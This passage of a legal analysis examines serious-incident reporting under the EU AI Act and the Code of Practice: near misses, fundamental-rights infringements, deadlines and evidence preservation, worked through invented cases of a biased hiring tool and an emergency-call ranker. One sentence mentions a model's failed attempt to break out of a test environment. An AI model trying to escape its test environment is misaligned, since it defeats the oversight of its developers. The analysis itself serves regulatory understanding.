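The Commission's reporting template for systemic-risk models, released on 4 November 2025, lets providers describe a serious incident but is little help in deciding whether one has occurred. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the template's fields match the information that signatories provide under the Code. They include the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the outputs that contributed to the harm. As act legal points out, the Commission does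 not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes doubtful cases easier to report.

### Incidents before release or inside the developer

Signatories of the Code report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". In its July 2025 guidelines, quoted by the news site PPC Land, the Commission says this lifecycle starts with "the large pre-training run", when a model learns from most of its data. It includes all the provider's later development of the model. The Code therefore covers incidents that happen during testing, before any customer has access.

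Whether the Act does so is less clear, because Article 55 applies to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by putting it on the market. If ModelCo is testing an update to a model it already sells, it meets this condition, because it is already a provider and the update is part of the same model's lifecycle.

An entirely new model that no customer has used is a harder case. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out an argument that such a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service internally. Under this argument, the Act would apply if ModelCo's engineers wrote code with the new model through an in-house assistant, but the model would remain outside the Act until release if ModelCo kept it out of any such system.

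The argument draws on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer integrates it into a system of its own. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and notes that the Commission's guidelines quote it without explaining its limits. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to their obligations. Serious incidents during internal use are therefore probably reportable under the Act, while those during training, before the model is part of any system, are probably reportable only under the Code.

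In either case, one of the listed harms must have occurred. A model's failed attempt to break out of a test environment does not count, however alarming it is, because it caused none of those harms.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses fall outside Article 3(49), which requires the incident or malfunction to lead to harm. If the radiologist spots the tumour that the software missed and treats the patient in time, the software has malfunctioned but there is no serious incident. The "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73 allows for doubt about whether the system caused the harm, but the harm must still have occurred.

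The legislators could have defined "serious incident" more broadly. Article 3 also defines a "widespread infringement", which includes conduct that is "likely to harm" people's collective interests. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, counts an incident as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption. The Commission's draft does not use either text to widen Article 73, and even a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

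Under the Code, the AI Office receives some information about near misses. Before releasing a model, signatories send the Office a Model Report that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if near misses seriously undermine that explanation. When they report a serious incident, they also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on earlier near misses. But the Code doesn't require them to report a near miss by itself, and Article 73 has no equivalent of the Model Report or of including these patterns in incident reports.

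The argument for including near misses is that the Commission wants reporting to provide early warning, and a report filed after a death comes too late to prevent it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. A radiologist who catches ten tumours the software missed learns much the same about the software as one who catches nine and misses the tenth, but only the second case contains a serious incident.

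*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) addresses the objection that near misses are too vague to report. Its proposal relies on a "national security case", a set of claims about why an AI system is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims counts as an incident, whether or not it did damage. For example, a novice using the system to design and spread malware would weaken a claim that the system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. This test is clearer than asking whether something bad could have happened, but the paper concedes that it also gives providers a reason to make as few claims as possible.

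The main argument against a duty to report near misses is that there would be too many reports. If ToolCo's tool scores 200,000 CVs a year and misjudges 2% of them, it makes 4,000 errors a year, many of which could have contributed to an unlawful rejection. A near miss between two aircraft is a distinct and fairly rare event, whereas an AI system that is sometimes wrong produces possible near misses all day. An authority that received them all might overlook the few that mattered.

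By comparison, EU cybersecurity law makes reporting near misses voluntary, both under NIS2, which defines the term, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) describes this as sensible, because such reports often contain little useful information and mandatory reporting would presumably have required large investments and much coordination.

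Companies already object to the burden of reporting actual harm. AFME's members expect to report the same event under financial, data-protection and product-security laws, and they want a "report once" principle. AFME did not discuss near misses, but a duty to report them could add to this duplication.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends extending Article 73 to all types of incidents, with a common classification. It also suggests rewarding voluntary disclosure of near misses with liability protection or regulatory credit for good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a precedent in US aviation, where people who voluntarily report safety problems receive limited immunity from enforcement.

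The volume argument is strong for Article 73, which will cover many providers of ordinary business software, but much weaker for Article 55, which applies to a handful of companies that already monitor their models closely. A short list of specific events would also avoid most of the vagueness for these companies. The Code's rule on stolen weights already works this way, since signatories report the theft without waiting to see whether anyone uses the weights to cause harm.

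For high-risk systems, a voluntary channel with some legal protection seems more practical than a duty to report. Article 73 currently offers no such protection. If ToolCo discovered a bias before any applicant lost an interview, telling the Belgian authority could lead to an investigation and would not benefit ToolCo.

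## Infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents

Article 3(49)(c) counts "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. The other parts of the definition cover visible damage, such as a death or a wrecked substation, while this part depends on whether somebody broke the law. This part matters most for hiring, credit and exam software, which rarely causes physical injury.

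### Which laws count

According to the European Commission's draft guidance, the rights in question are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include equality, privacy and the protection of personal data. Interference with one of these rights is not enough. Somebody must also have broken an obligation in EU law that exists to protect it. The draft does not name the laws that contain such obligations, but the obvious candidates are the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and four directives on equal treatment:

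| Directive | Protected grounds | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Race Equality Directive (2000) | racial or ethnic origin | work, education, healthcare, goods and services |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000) | religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | work and vocational training |
| Directive on equal treatment in employment (2006) | sex | work and vocational training |
| Directive on goods and services (2004) | sex | goods and services, but not education |

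In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for national equality bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) says these bodies work on the same six grounds. EU law protects all six in employment but not everywhere else, so a fault that counts as a serious incident in a hiring tool may not count as one in other software.

Suppose exam software in an ordinary secondary school marks girls down. Neither of the directives on sex discrimination applies, because one covers only vocational training and the other excludes education. The GDPR probably does apply, since it requires schools to process personal data fairly and its first article lists the protection of fundamental rights among its aims. The breach of data protection law would then make the event a serious incident.

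One of the Commission's examples may fail the test. In it, a system that decides whose electricity to cut when supply is short uses a proxy for household income, and so cuts off poor areas. The Charter prohibits discrimination based on property or social origin, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and Member States when they apply EU law. None of the four directives covers income. Unless the poor areas are also home to an ethnic minority, or energy law contains a suitable rule, it is hard to say which obligation the power company has broken.

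The draft's example about water pipes is safer because the Race Equality Directive covers services. In that example, a system delays repairs in some neighbourhoods because it uses a variable that correlates with ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2015, after a Bulgarian power company had mounted electricity meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The Court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain of it.

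A directive binds governments, which turn it into national law, so a Belgian employer that discriminates breaks Belgian law rather than the directive itself. The fundamental-rights part of the serious-incident definition must include national laws that implement directives, or it would miss most discrimination by private companies, including the Commission's hiring examples.

This part of the definition also does not specify who must have broken the law. In hiring, the ban on discrimination mainly binds the employer. If ToolCo's tool marks down applicants with North African surnames and the supermarket chain relies on the ranking, the chain has probably committed the infringement. ToolCo must still report the infringement because its system led to it.

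A fair tool can also be part of an infringement. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A supermarket chain that rejects everyone outside the top twenty without opening their CVs may break this rule even if the ranking is accurate. But the fault then lies in how the chain set up its hiring, and ToolCo has nothing to report unless there was an incident or malfunction of the tool.

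Read literally, this part of the definition also covers trivial breaches. If ToolCo's deletion routine fails and 300 CVs stay on a server two days too long, a malfunction has led to a GDPR infringement. The AI Act's own rules exist partly to protect fundamental rights, so a logging fault that breaches them might count as well.

### The draft's test of scale and gravity

The Commission's answer is to read the limb narrowly. Under the draft, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It gives these examples:

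- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, or who live in certain neighbourhoods;
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls this a "high threshold". The Commission's reason for it is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action.

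The legal basis for limiting reports to serious infringements is weaker. Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" for harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not for infringements of fundamental rights. The natural inference is that the legislators regarded any such infringement as serious enough to report. The Commission acknowledges the missing word and replies that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. This reply is nearly circular, because Article 3(49) itself defines "serious incident".

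The OECD's definitions, which the draft quotes, give the Commission some help. An "AI incident" includes any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, while a "serious AI incident" requires a serious breach. The Act's wording is closer to the definition of an "AI incident". But the OECD published its definitions in May 2024, after the legislators had settled the Act's text, so the wording doesn't show that they deliberately chose the lower threshold.

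Some filter is necessary to exclude cases like the CVs on the server, but the draft's filter is too strict because it requires both gravity and scale. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches a man to a wanted suspect, and he spends four days in a cell. If this infringes an EU obligation, few interferences with a person's rights are graver, but the draft's filter would exclude it because it affected only one person. A test that required either gravity or scale would cover his case and still exclude the CVs.

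The draft is also inconsistent about scale. Its example of a wrongly refused loan involves a single person, and AFME, the banking lobby group, pointed out that the guidance refers to a large scale in one place but seems to include single incidents elsewhere. Guidance cannot change the Act, so a provider that does not report a small but clear infringement risks the Court of Justice disagreeing with the Commission.

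### Deciding that someone broke the law

When a patient dies, the hospital and the software company may argue for months about the cause, but nobody disputes the death. With discrimination, it can be clear what the tool did but unclear whether it infringed anyone's rights. ToolCo can prove from the scores that its tool ranked the women lower, but it may still not know whether anyone broke the law.

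The answer depends partly on how the tool reached the scores. If it used an applicant's sex directly, that is direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only in narrow cases, such as casting an actor for a female role. If it used a neutral criterion that disadvantages women, such as unbroken employment, that is indirect discrimination, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. ToolCo, unlike the chain, does not know whether unbroken employment is necessary for running a supermarket. It would still have to reach a legal conclusion about its customer's business and send it to a regulator.

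Article 73 allows for doubt, but mostly about causation. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough, which helps the software company in the hospital example because it is unsure about the cause. This does not directly help ToolCo, which is sure about the cause but unsure whether there is a serious incident.

The better reading applies the same standard to both questions, so that ToolCo reports when an infringement is reasonably likely. If suspicion were never enough, a provider could avoid reporting by never asking a lawyer, which would defeat this part of the definition. EU equality law offers a workable test. If an applicant shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. ToolCo could treat such facts as enough for a report, without deciding whether the chain would win in court.

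Companies also need data to see a pattern. Applicants rarely state their ethnicity on a CV, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data would not suffice. Deployers and model providers may do so too, but the article does not require them to look for bias, so the supermarket chain can lawfully remain unaware of a pattern in its own applications.

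### A hiring tool with dates and numbers

Suppose ToolCo launches a new tool in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. From February to April, the supermarket chain fills 20 management-trainee jobs and receives 4,000 applications, half from men and half from women. It interviews the top 20 applicants for each job, a total of 400 people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
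| Interviewed | 280 | 120 |
| Rejected before interview | 1,720 (86%) | 1,880 (94%) |
| Chance of an interview | 14% | 6% |

A woman's chance of an interview is less than half of a man's, although the rejection rates look fairly similar. If women had had the same chance as men, 80 more of them would have been interviewed. The gap is eight percentage points, whereas random variation would typically produce a gap of about one.

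On 8 May 2028, the chain's head of recruitment complains to ToolCo that the interview lists contain few women. ToolCo compares the scores and obtains the interview rates by 22 May. It also sees that the tool deducts points for career breaks, which more women than men have taken to care for children. On 19 June, an outside auditor confirms that this deduction caused the gap. On 10 September 2029, a Belgian court rules that the chain discriminated.

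ToolCo must report no later than 15 days after it "becomes aware of the serious incident". The draft repeats this phrase without explaining it, and the possible readings give very different deadlines:

| ToolCo becomes aware when | Date | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| it receives the complaint | 8 May 2028 | 23 May 2028 |
| its own figures make an infringement reasonably likely | 22 May 2028 | 6 June 2028 |
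| the audit confirms the bias | 19 June 2028 | 4 July 2028 |
| a court finds discrimination | 10 September 2029 | 25 September 2029 |

Waiting for the court would delay the report by more than a year while the tool kept ranking applicants, and waiting for the audit would let ToolCo choose its own deadline by deciding when to hire an auditor. That leaves the first two dates, and existing EU practice gives some support to each. Under guidance on medical devices, the reporting period starts when the first employee receives information about a potentially serious incident, which would mean 8 May. Data protection authorities applying the GDPR treat a company as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, which fits 22 May better.

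The second date suits this limb better. A complaint that a defibrillator failed already describes a possible serious incident, but a list with few women on it could have many explanations, including few female applicants. ToolCo should still not have the full 15 days after 22 May, because by that date it has also established that its tool caused the gap. Article 73 requires a report "immediately" after that, so 6 June is only the outer limit. A cautious provider would send an incomplete first report by 23 May, which Article 73(5) allows.

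It is less clear whether the case is large enough to meet the draft's threshold. The tool did not exclude women, since 120 of them got interviews, and 80 lost interviews at one employer may not count as large-scale. If 25 other employers use the tool with similar results, about 2,000 more women are affected. It makes sense to count all these employers together, because the definition concerns an incident of the AI system and they all use the same system. ToolCo would then need figures from all its customers to know whether it had a duty to report.

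Article 73(3) also shortens the deadline to two days for a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three Member States at once. If the tool disadvantages women in Belgium, Spain and France, ToolCo's last day to report might be 24 May. But if each employer commits its own infringement, no single operator is responsible in all three countries. The draft's examples of the collective interests involved are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether discrimination counts.

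### When other EU laws already require a report

Article 73(9) and (10) reduce reporting for companies that already report incidents under other EU laws. Under Article 73, these companies only have to report serious incidents that are infringements of fundamental rights.

Paragraph 10 covers medical devices, whoever makes them. The Commission's draft guidance has an empty placeholder after the words "For example", and the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* asked respondents to supply examples. One could be software that misses heart attacks in women more often than in men because its training data came mostly from men. That could breach the directive on goods and services. The directive's recitals accept differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women, but the manufacturer probably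 could not rely on them because this difference would result from a gap in the training data.

Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems, and it applies only if the provider is subject to another EU law with "equivalent" reporting obligations. The Act does not list these laws. The draft accepts the laws on essential services and cybersecurity as equivalent, along with DORA, the law on digital resilience in finance. It leaves the overlap with the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act for later.

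For finance, the draft describes a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. In another example, an insurer's tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some customers' premiums. A DORA report would not normally cover either event, because DORA concerns failures and attacks that affect IT systems, and both tools could be running without interruption.

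The Act is narrower than A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* suggests, which summarises the position as covering "AI systems in financial services" in general. If a bank builds its own credit-scoring system, the bank is the provider and DORA applies to it, so paragraph 9 does too. If an independent software firm sells the system to the bank, the firm is the provider. It normally has no reporting duty under DORA, so all of Article 3(49) still applies to it.

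The draft confuses this point by referring to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", although software cannot be a financial entity. AFME proposed "ICT systems deployed by financial entities" instead. This corrects the mistake but makes the exemption depend on the deployer, whereas the Act makes it depend on the provider.

The exemption spares banks few reports, because credit-scoring systems rarely cause deaths or destroy infrastructure. AFME could not identify any incident that would require a report under the AI Act alone, apart from those involving fundamental rights, which it argued the GDPR already covers. It therefore asked the Commission to extend the exemption to these incidents, which would leave banks with almost nothing to report under Article 73.

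AFME is partly right about overlap. The GDPR requires companies to report personal data breaches, which it defines as security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. In one of AFME's examples, a credit-scoring system receives corrupted data about clients from one region and misjudges their risk. If a security failure altered the data, that may be such a breach. But when ToolCo's tool deducts points for career breaks, the CVs are accurate and secure, so there is no breach to report. The Commission could not grant AFME's request through guidance anyway, because paragraph 9 expressly keeps the duty to report infringements of fundamental rights.

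Paragraph 9 also applies on the AI Office system route. Paragraph 10 does not, but medical devices never take that route.

### One model behind many infringements

ModelCo's duty under Article 55 extends to infringements in tools that other companies built. In an example AFME supplied for the consultation, an update to a general-purpose model introduces a new bias, and a recruitment system built on the model begins to mark down a particular group. The recruitment system's provider has changed nothing, so it may not look for a fault.

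Suppose 60 small employers in ten countries use various hiring tools built on ModelCo's model. After the update, each receives applications from 50 men and 50 women and interviews six men and four women. No employer could distinguish that result from chance. Together, they have interviewed 360 of 3,000 men (12%) and 240 of 3,000 women (8%), a gap that chance almost never produces in groups of that size. The infringements can be detected only in the combined figures, so every employer would miss them, and most of the tools' providers probably would too.

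ModelCo doesn't have those figures, because it does not know whom the employers interviewed. It is still the company best able to find the common cause, and it could test its own model by sending the same invented CVs to the old and new versions, once with male names and once with female ones. If the gap between male and female names differed between versions, that would show that the update changed how the model treats women. It would not show that any of the 60 employers broke the law. That depends on how they used the scores and on any justification they have, which ModelCo knows least about.

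The draft's test of scale does not apply to systemic-risk models, because the draft expressly excludes Article 55. The Code of Practice repeats the fundamental-rights part of the definition without adding a threshold. Read literally, that part requires far too many reports. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, the error may infringe the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, and a model with hundreds of millions of users could make many such errors every day.

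A sensible threshold would count the people affected across all the systems that use the model. It would exclude most isolated errors but include the cases at the 60 employers, none of which would meet a large-scale test alone. According to act legal's list of deadlines, signatories of the Code have 15 days to report an infringement of fundamental rights. They may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, so ModelCo could send one report about the update instead of 60 about individual employers.

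### The dispute in the 2025 consultation

The Commission's consultation on the draft ran for six weeks, until 7 November 2025. Respondents who disagreed with the draft's examples of fundamental rights infringements had 500 characters to explain why. They could also describe infringements that do and do not interfere significantly with Charter rights on a large scale. The Commission promised a summary of the results but does not seem to have published one, so the only public responses are those that organisations released themselves.

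The objective criterion that AFME wanted could be a fixed number of victims. This would be easy to apply, but the result would depend on how long a fault had lasted. With a threshold of 100 people, ToolCo would have nothing to report after three months and 80 lost interviews, but would reach the threshold during the fourth month. A provider could also stay below the threshold by counting the victims at each customer separately. A list of factors, such as the number of people affected and the importance of what they lost, would be less certain but harder to manipulate.

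AFME also objected that discrimination and employment law already govern these situations, and that the guidance should not amend them indirectly. These laws prohibit the same conduct, but they generally rely on victims to complain, and an employer that discovers discrimination in its own hiring does not have to report it. The fundamental-rights limb adds a duty to report without changing the definition of discrimination. The draft guidance's test of scale already gives BSA's members the proportionality they asked for under this limb.

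Outside industry, *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) is an expanded version of the answers from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, published because of the form's "extremely short character limit". A limit makes hundreds of answers easier to compare, but it suits a question about broken substations better than one about discrimination, where a useful example has to set out the facts, the obligation and any justification.

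For rejected applicants, another weakness of the draft is that harm to a small minority can never count as large-scale. If a hiring tool rejects all twelve wheelchair users who apply to the supermarket chain, it affects fewer people than a slight bias against women would. The Commission could answer that its hiring example refers to excluding candidates and gives no minimum number. The draft would be clearer if it measured scale against the size of the group, so that rejecting all twelve would count.

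The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) was more concerned about access to evidence. It warned that the AI Omnibus would make rights bodies request documents through market surveillance authorities, causing "avoidable friction, delay, and potential refusals". The final text keeps that arrangement but requires the authorities to provide access without undue delay, and it preserves any powers the bodies have under other laws. Access matters for fundamental-rights incidents because the provider is the first to judge whether the law has been infringed. If ToolCo wrongly decides that the chain's preference for unbroken careers is justified, it sends no report, and an equality body would have to find the discrimination some other way.

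## Reporting an incident with a high-risk system under Article 73

A provider that suspects a serious incident often has to act before it understands what happened. The deployer usually alerts the provider, which then judges whether its system was involved, reports to the right authority within 2, 10 or 15 days, and investigates without destroying the evidence. Article 73 sets the time limits, and much of the practical detail comes from the Commission's draft guidance.

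### The status of the guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, nearly eight weeks late, and seems to have published no final version since. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on a Commission website, still described guidance on incident reporting as work for the coming year. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the guidance as a draft on a page that includes the new high-risk dates from the July 2026 amendments.

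The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 73. Its text, from the European Parliament and Council, also sets no new deadline for this guidance, although it sets one for the guidance on monitoring plans. The Omnibus did make parts of the draft guidance out of date, because the draft still includes machinery among the products covered by Article 73 and doesn't mention the providers that now report to the AI Office. Other parts are unfinished, such as the paragraph on when a provider should contact the outside bodies that assess products, which breaks off after the word "if".

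A final version could therefore change some of the details below, such as the draft's 24-hour limits, but not the limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, because those are in the Act.

### The deployer's alert

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The authority may therefore learn of an incident on the same day as the provider, even if the provider does not report it.

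If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary adjustments. The draft treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, so a provider that does not check its messages over a long weekend could leave the deployer responsible for the report. The deployer can describe the harm and hand over its own records, but it usually cannot examine the software, so the authority would get a prompt report with little information about the cause.

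The alert works less well for discrimination, because the deployer may have to report its own unlawful conduct. Article 26(5) requires the Belgian supermarket chain to do so only after it has identified an infringement that counts as a serious incident, so a cautious chain might complain to ToolCo about "unbalanced lists" and look no further. ToolCo will probably learn more by comparing its own scores than by waiting for its customers' alerts.

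### When the provider must report

Article 73(2) requires a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and sets an outer limit of 15 days from awareness of the incident. The period must also reflect the incident's severity, so a provider that learns an incident has put a dozen people in hospital should not take all 15 days.

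The outer limit makes sense only if a provider can become aware of a serious incident before it establishes that its system led to the harm. An event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so if awareness required knowing this, the provider would already have established the link and the limit would never matter. Awareness can therefore begin when the provider knows of a harm and of facts that point to its system. That is usually the day the alert arrives for a death or an injury, but later for discrimination, as in ToolCo's case.

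In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This probably refers to a deployer that has to file the report itself, but it could mean that the deployer's knowledge starts the provider's period. The draft is inconsistent on this point. It mentions only the provider's awareness where it sets out the three limits, but the two days for infrastructure run from when the "provider/deployer" became aware. A provider can avoid the question by counting from the earlier date, which leaves it about a day less to report if the deployer alerted it promptly.

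| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

A provider has longer to report a death than a disruption of critical infrastructure. But it must report a death immediately once it "suspects" a causal relationship between the system and the death, which is an earlier trigger than for other harms. Article 73 does not specify which limit applies if a disruption of critical infrastructure also kills someone, so the provider should use the shorter one.

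### Widespread infringements

A widespread infringement is an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals' interests and affects several countries. Article 3(61) describes two forms:

- It harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people who live in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated or took place, where the provider is based or, if the deployer committed it, where the deployer is based.
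- The same operator commits it in at least three Member States at the same time, with common features such as the same unlawful practice, and it causes or is likely to cause harm to collective interests.

According to the draft, a collective interest is one that EU law protects and a group of people shares. Women's interest in equal treatment at work fits that description, though the draft's examples are broader, such as public health.

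The second form may not apply to biased hiring in Belgium, Spain and France if each employer commits its own infringement. But in the draft, "act or omission" includes anything causally related to the system, and ToolCo may have broken the law itself, for example by skipping the check for bias in its training data that Article 10 of the Act requires. That single omission in the Netherlands would harm applicants in three other Member States, and the first form requires only two.

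The shorter time limit can start to apply while the longer one is already running. In the earlier example, ToolCo had until 6 June 2028 at the latest to report the gap in the Belgian chain's interviews. If figures from Spain and France arrive on 29 May and show the same gap, the deadline becomes 31 May. This gives ToolCo a small reason not to ask its other customers for figures, even though those figures would show how far the problem extends.

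### Choosing the authority

The provider reports to the Member State where the incident occurred, which is easy to identify for a lift accident but harder for software. Suppose the Belgian chain rejects an applicant who lives in Lille, and the tool runs on a server in Ireland. The most natural reading is that the incident occurred in Belgium, where the chain made its decision. Under the draft, a provider that does not know the exact location should use the deployer's place of business, which is also in Belgium.

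Article 73(1) refers in the plural to the authorities of the "Member States" where the incident occurred. If the tool disadvantages women in Belgium, Spain and France, ToolCo should probably report in all three countries, and Article 73 provides no single entry point. A provider under the AI Office's exclusive supervision instead sends one report to the Office.

### An incomplete first report

Article 73(5) allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one, and the draft recommends this whenever the provider could not otherwise report in time.

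An initial report is the better choice when the harm is clear but the cause is not, when the missing facts depend on someone else, such as a coroner or an outside auditor, or when the provider does not yet know which time limit applies. Waiting makes sense only if the missing fact will arrive within a day or so and the provider has no duty to report immediately. A report with almost no facts also has a drawback, because the authority's seven days to take measures start when it receives the notification.

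The initial report should state what the provider does not know. "We have not established whether the ranking caused the delay" is more useful to an authority than a confident guess that the provider later withdraws. Article 73 sets no date for the complete report, whereas NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A provider could therefore meet the first deadline under Article 73 and then leave the report incomplete, unless the authority pressed for the rest.

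### What the report should contain

The Commission published a reporting template with the draft guidance. The template is meant to standardise reporting and harmonise the information that authorities receive, according to the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *Publication of draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. DLA Piper describes it as a way to ensure that providers record the correct minimum information.

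Article 73 itself does not list the contents of a report. Whatever the final form looks like, an authority will need certain facts to check the time limit, confirm that it is the right authority and decide what to do. In the hiring case, ToolCo could supply them on 23 May 2028, the day after it obtained the interview rates:

| Information | ToolCo's answer |
|---|---|
| Provider, system and version | ToolCo's hiring tool, in the version used from February to April 2028 |
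| Deployer, place and dates | Supermarket chain, Belgium, February to April 2028 |
| When and how the provider became aware | 22 May 2028, from its own figures, after a complaint on 8 May |
| Harm and people affected | Probable sex discrimination; 6% of women interviewed, against 14% of men |
| Evidence of the cause | The tool deducts points for career breaks |
| What is still unknown | The result of the audit; whether the chain can justify the deduction |
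| Measures taken or planned | Copies of the scores and settings kept; removal of the deduction planned |

ToolCo should also name the legal obligation it thinks was infringed, in this case equal treatment of men and women at work. The authority has to inform the Article 77 bodies about such cases, but it could easily mistake a report that mentions only "lower scores for some applicants" for a report of a technical fault. Article 73 does not require ToolCo to name ModelCo's model, but doing so would help the authority spot other reports about tools built on it.

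### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. In practice it starts investigating earlier, because it cannot otherwise judge the causal link. ToolCo's risk assessment should cover every employer that uses the tool, since the same deduction affects all their applicants. The corrective action could be a new scoring rule, or a pause in ranking until one is ready.

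Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the people harmed. Even if ToolCo follows the procedure, the women who lost interviews may never learn that the tool treated them unfairly unless the chain or a public body contacts them.

The provider must also cooperate with the authorities. Under the draft, this includes responding within a reasonable time, and within 24 hours at the latest. A small firm could acknowledge a question in that time but would struggle to rerun thousands of CVs.

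Before informing the authorities, the provider must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act's wording covers only investigations, but the draft extends the rule to any change that could impair the authority's assessment. Its examples are updating software, replacing hardware or changing settings in the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

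The provider must inform the authority before repairing the system, but it does not have to wait for permission. This is sensible because a ban on repairs could keep a dangerous system running. The safest order is to copy the version that was in use, along with its settings, inputs and logs, then inform the authority, and then make changes. If people are in danger in the meantime, the deployer can stop relying on the system without altering it.

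Preserving evidence also protects the people harmed. Suppose ToolCo removes the deduction for career breaks, rescores the old CVs and overwrites the original results. The records would then contain a fairer ranking that the chain never used, and a woman who sued the chain would have lost some of her best evidence.

This rule applies to the system's provider. If ModelCo replaces its model with a newer version that night, ToolCo may no longer be able to reproduce the old scores, even though it has changed nothing itself.

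### A death after an emergency call

Annex III includes systems that rank emergency calls. In another invented example, DispatchCo, a Danish firm, launches one in January 2028. The tool analyses the audio of each call and suggests how urgent the call is. DispatchCo buys the underlying model from another company. Article 73 applies in full because no other EU law requires DispatchCo to report incidents.

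A Portuguese city's fire service uses the tool. On the night of Saturday 4 March 2028, a woman calls and whispers that she can smell smoke. The tool marks her call as low priority, and the operator accepts this. The fire engine arrives 14 minutes later than it otherwise would have, and a man on the third floor dies.

| Date (2028) | What is known | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A man has died and the engine was late. | Nobody connects the delay with the tool. |
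| 6 March | The fire service finds that the tool ranked the call as low priority. | Operators return to ranking calls themselves. In the evening, the fire service alerts DispatchCo and then the Portuguese authority. |
| 7 March | DispatchCo reads the alert. It does not know why the tool failed, or whether an earlier engine would have saved the man. | DispatchCo copies the version in use and its logs, asks the fire service to keep the recording, warns its other customers and files an initial report in Portugal. |
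| 9 March | The copied version gives the recording the same low ranking. | DispatchCo sends this result to the authority. |
| 14 March | In 400 recordings of real fires, the tool ranked 18 of 60 whispered calls (30%) as low priority, but only 10 of the other 340 (3%). | DispatchCo tells the authority how it will change the tool, and then releases the update. |
| 11 April | The fire investigator concludes that the man would probably have survived if the engine had come 14 minutes earlier. | DispatchCo files the complete report, with its risk assessment and the results of the update. |

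The report is due by 17 March, ten days after DispatchCo read the alert, or by 16 March if the period runs from the day the fire service found the ranking. DispatchCo should not wait for either date, because by 7 March it knows that someone has died and that its tool gave the call a low priority, which is enough to suspect a causal relationship. Its initial report can be a page long.

### Waiting for proof, or repairing too soon

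If DispatchCo waited for the fire investigator, it would file on 11 April, 25 days after the limit. It would also have kept quiet about a known death for five weeks while other cities went on using the tool. The Portuguese authority would have had the fire service's alert since 6 March and would probably ask why DispatchCo had sent nothing. DispatchCo's managers might still want to wait, to avoid blaming their product for a death it may not have caused. They have some reason to worry, since Article 73 does not protect a provider from the consequences of its report.

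Reporting early would have harmed the company less. If the investigator had found that the man died before the woman called, DispatchCo could have explained in its complete report that the tool did not cause the death.

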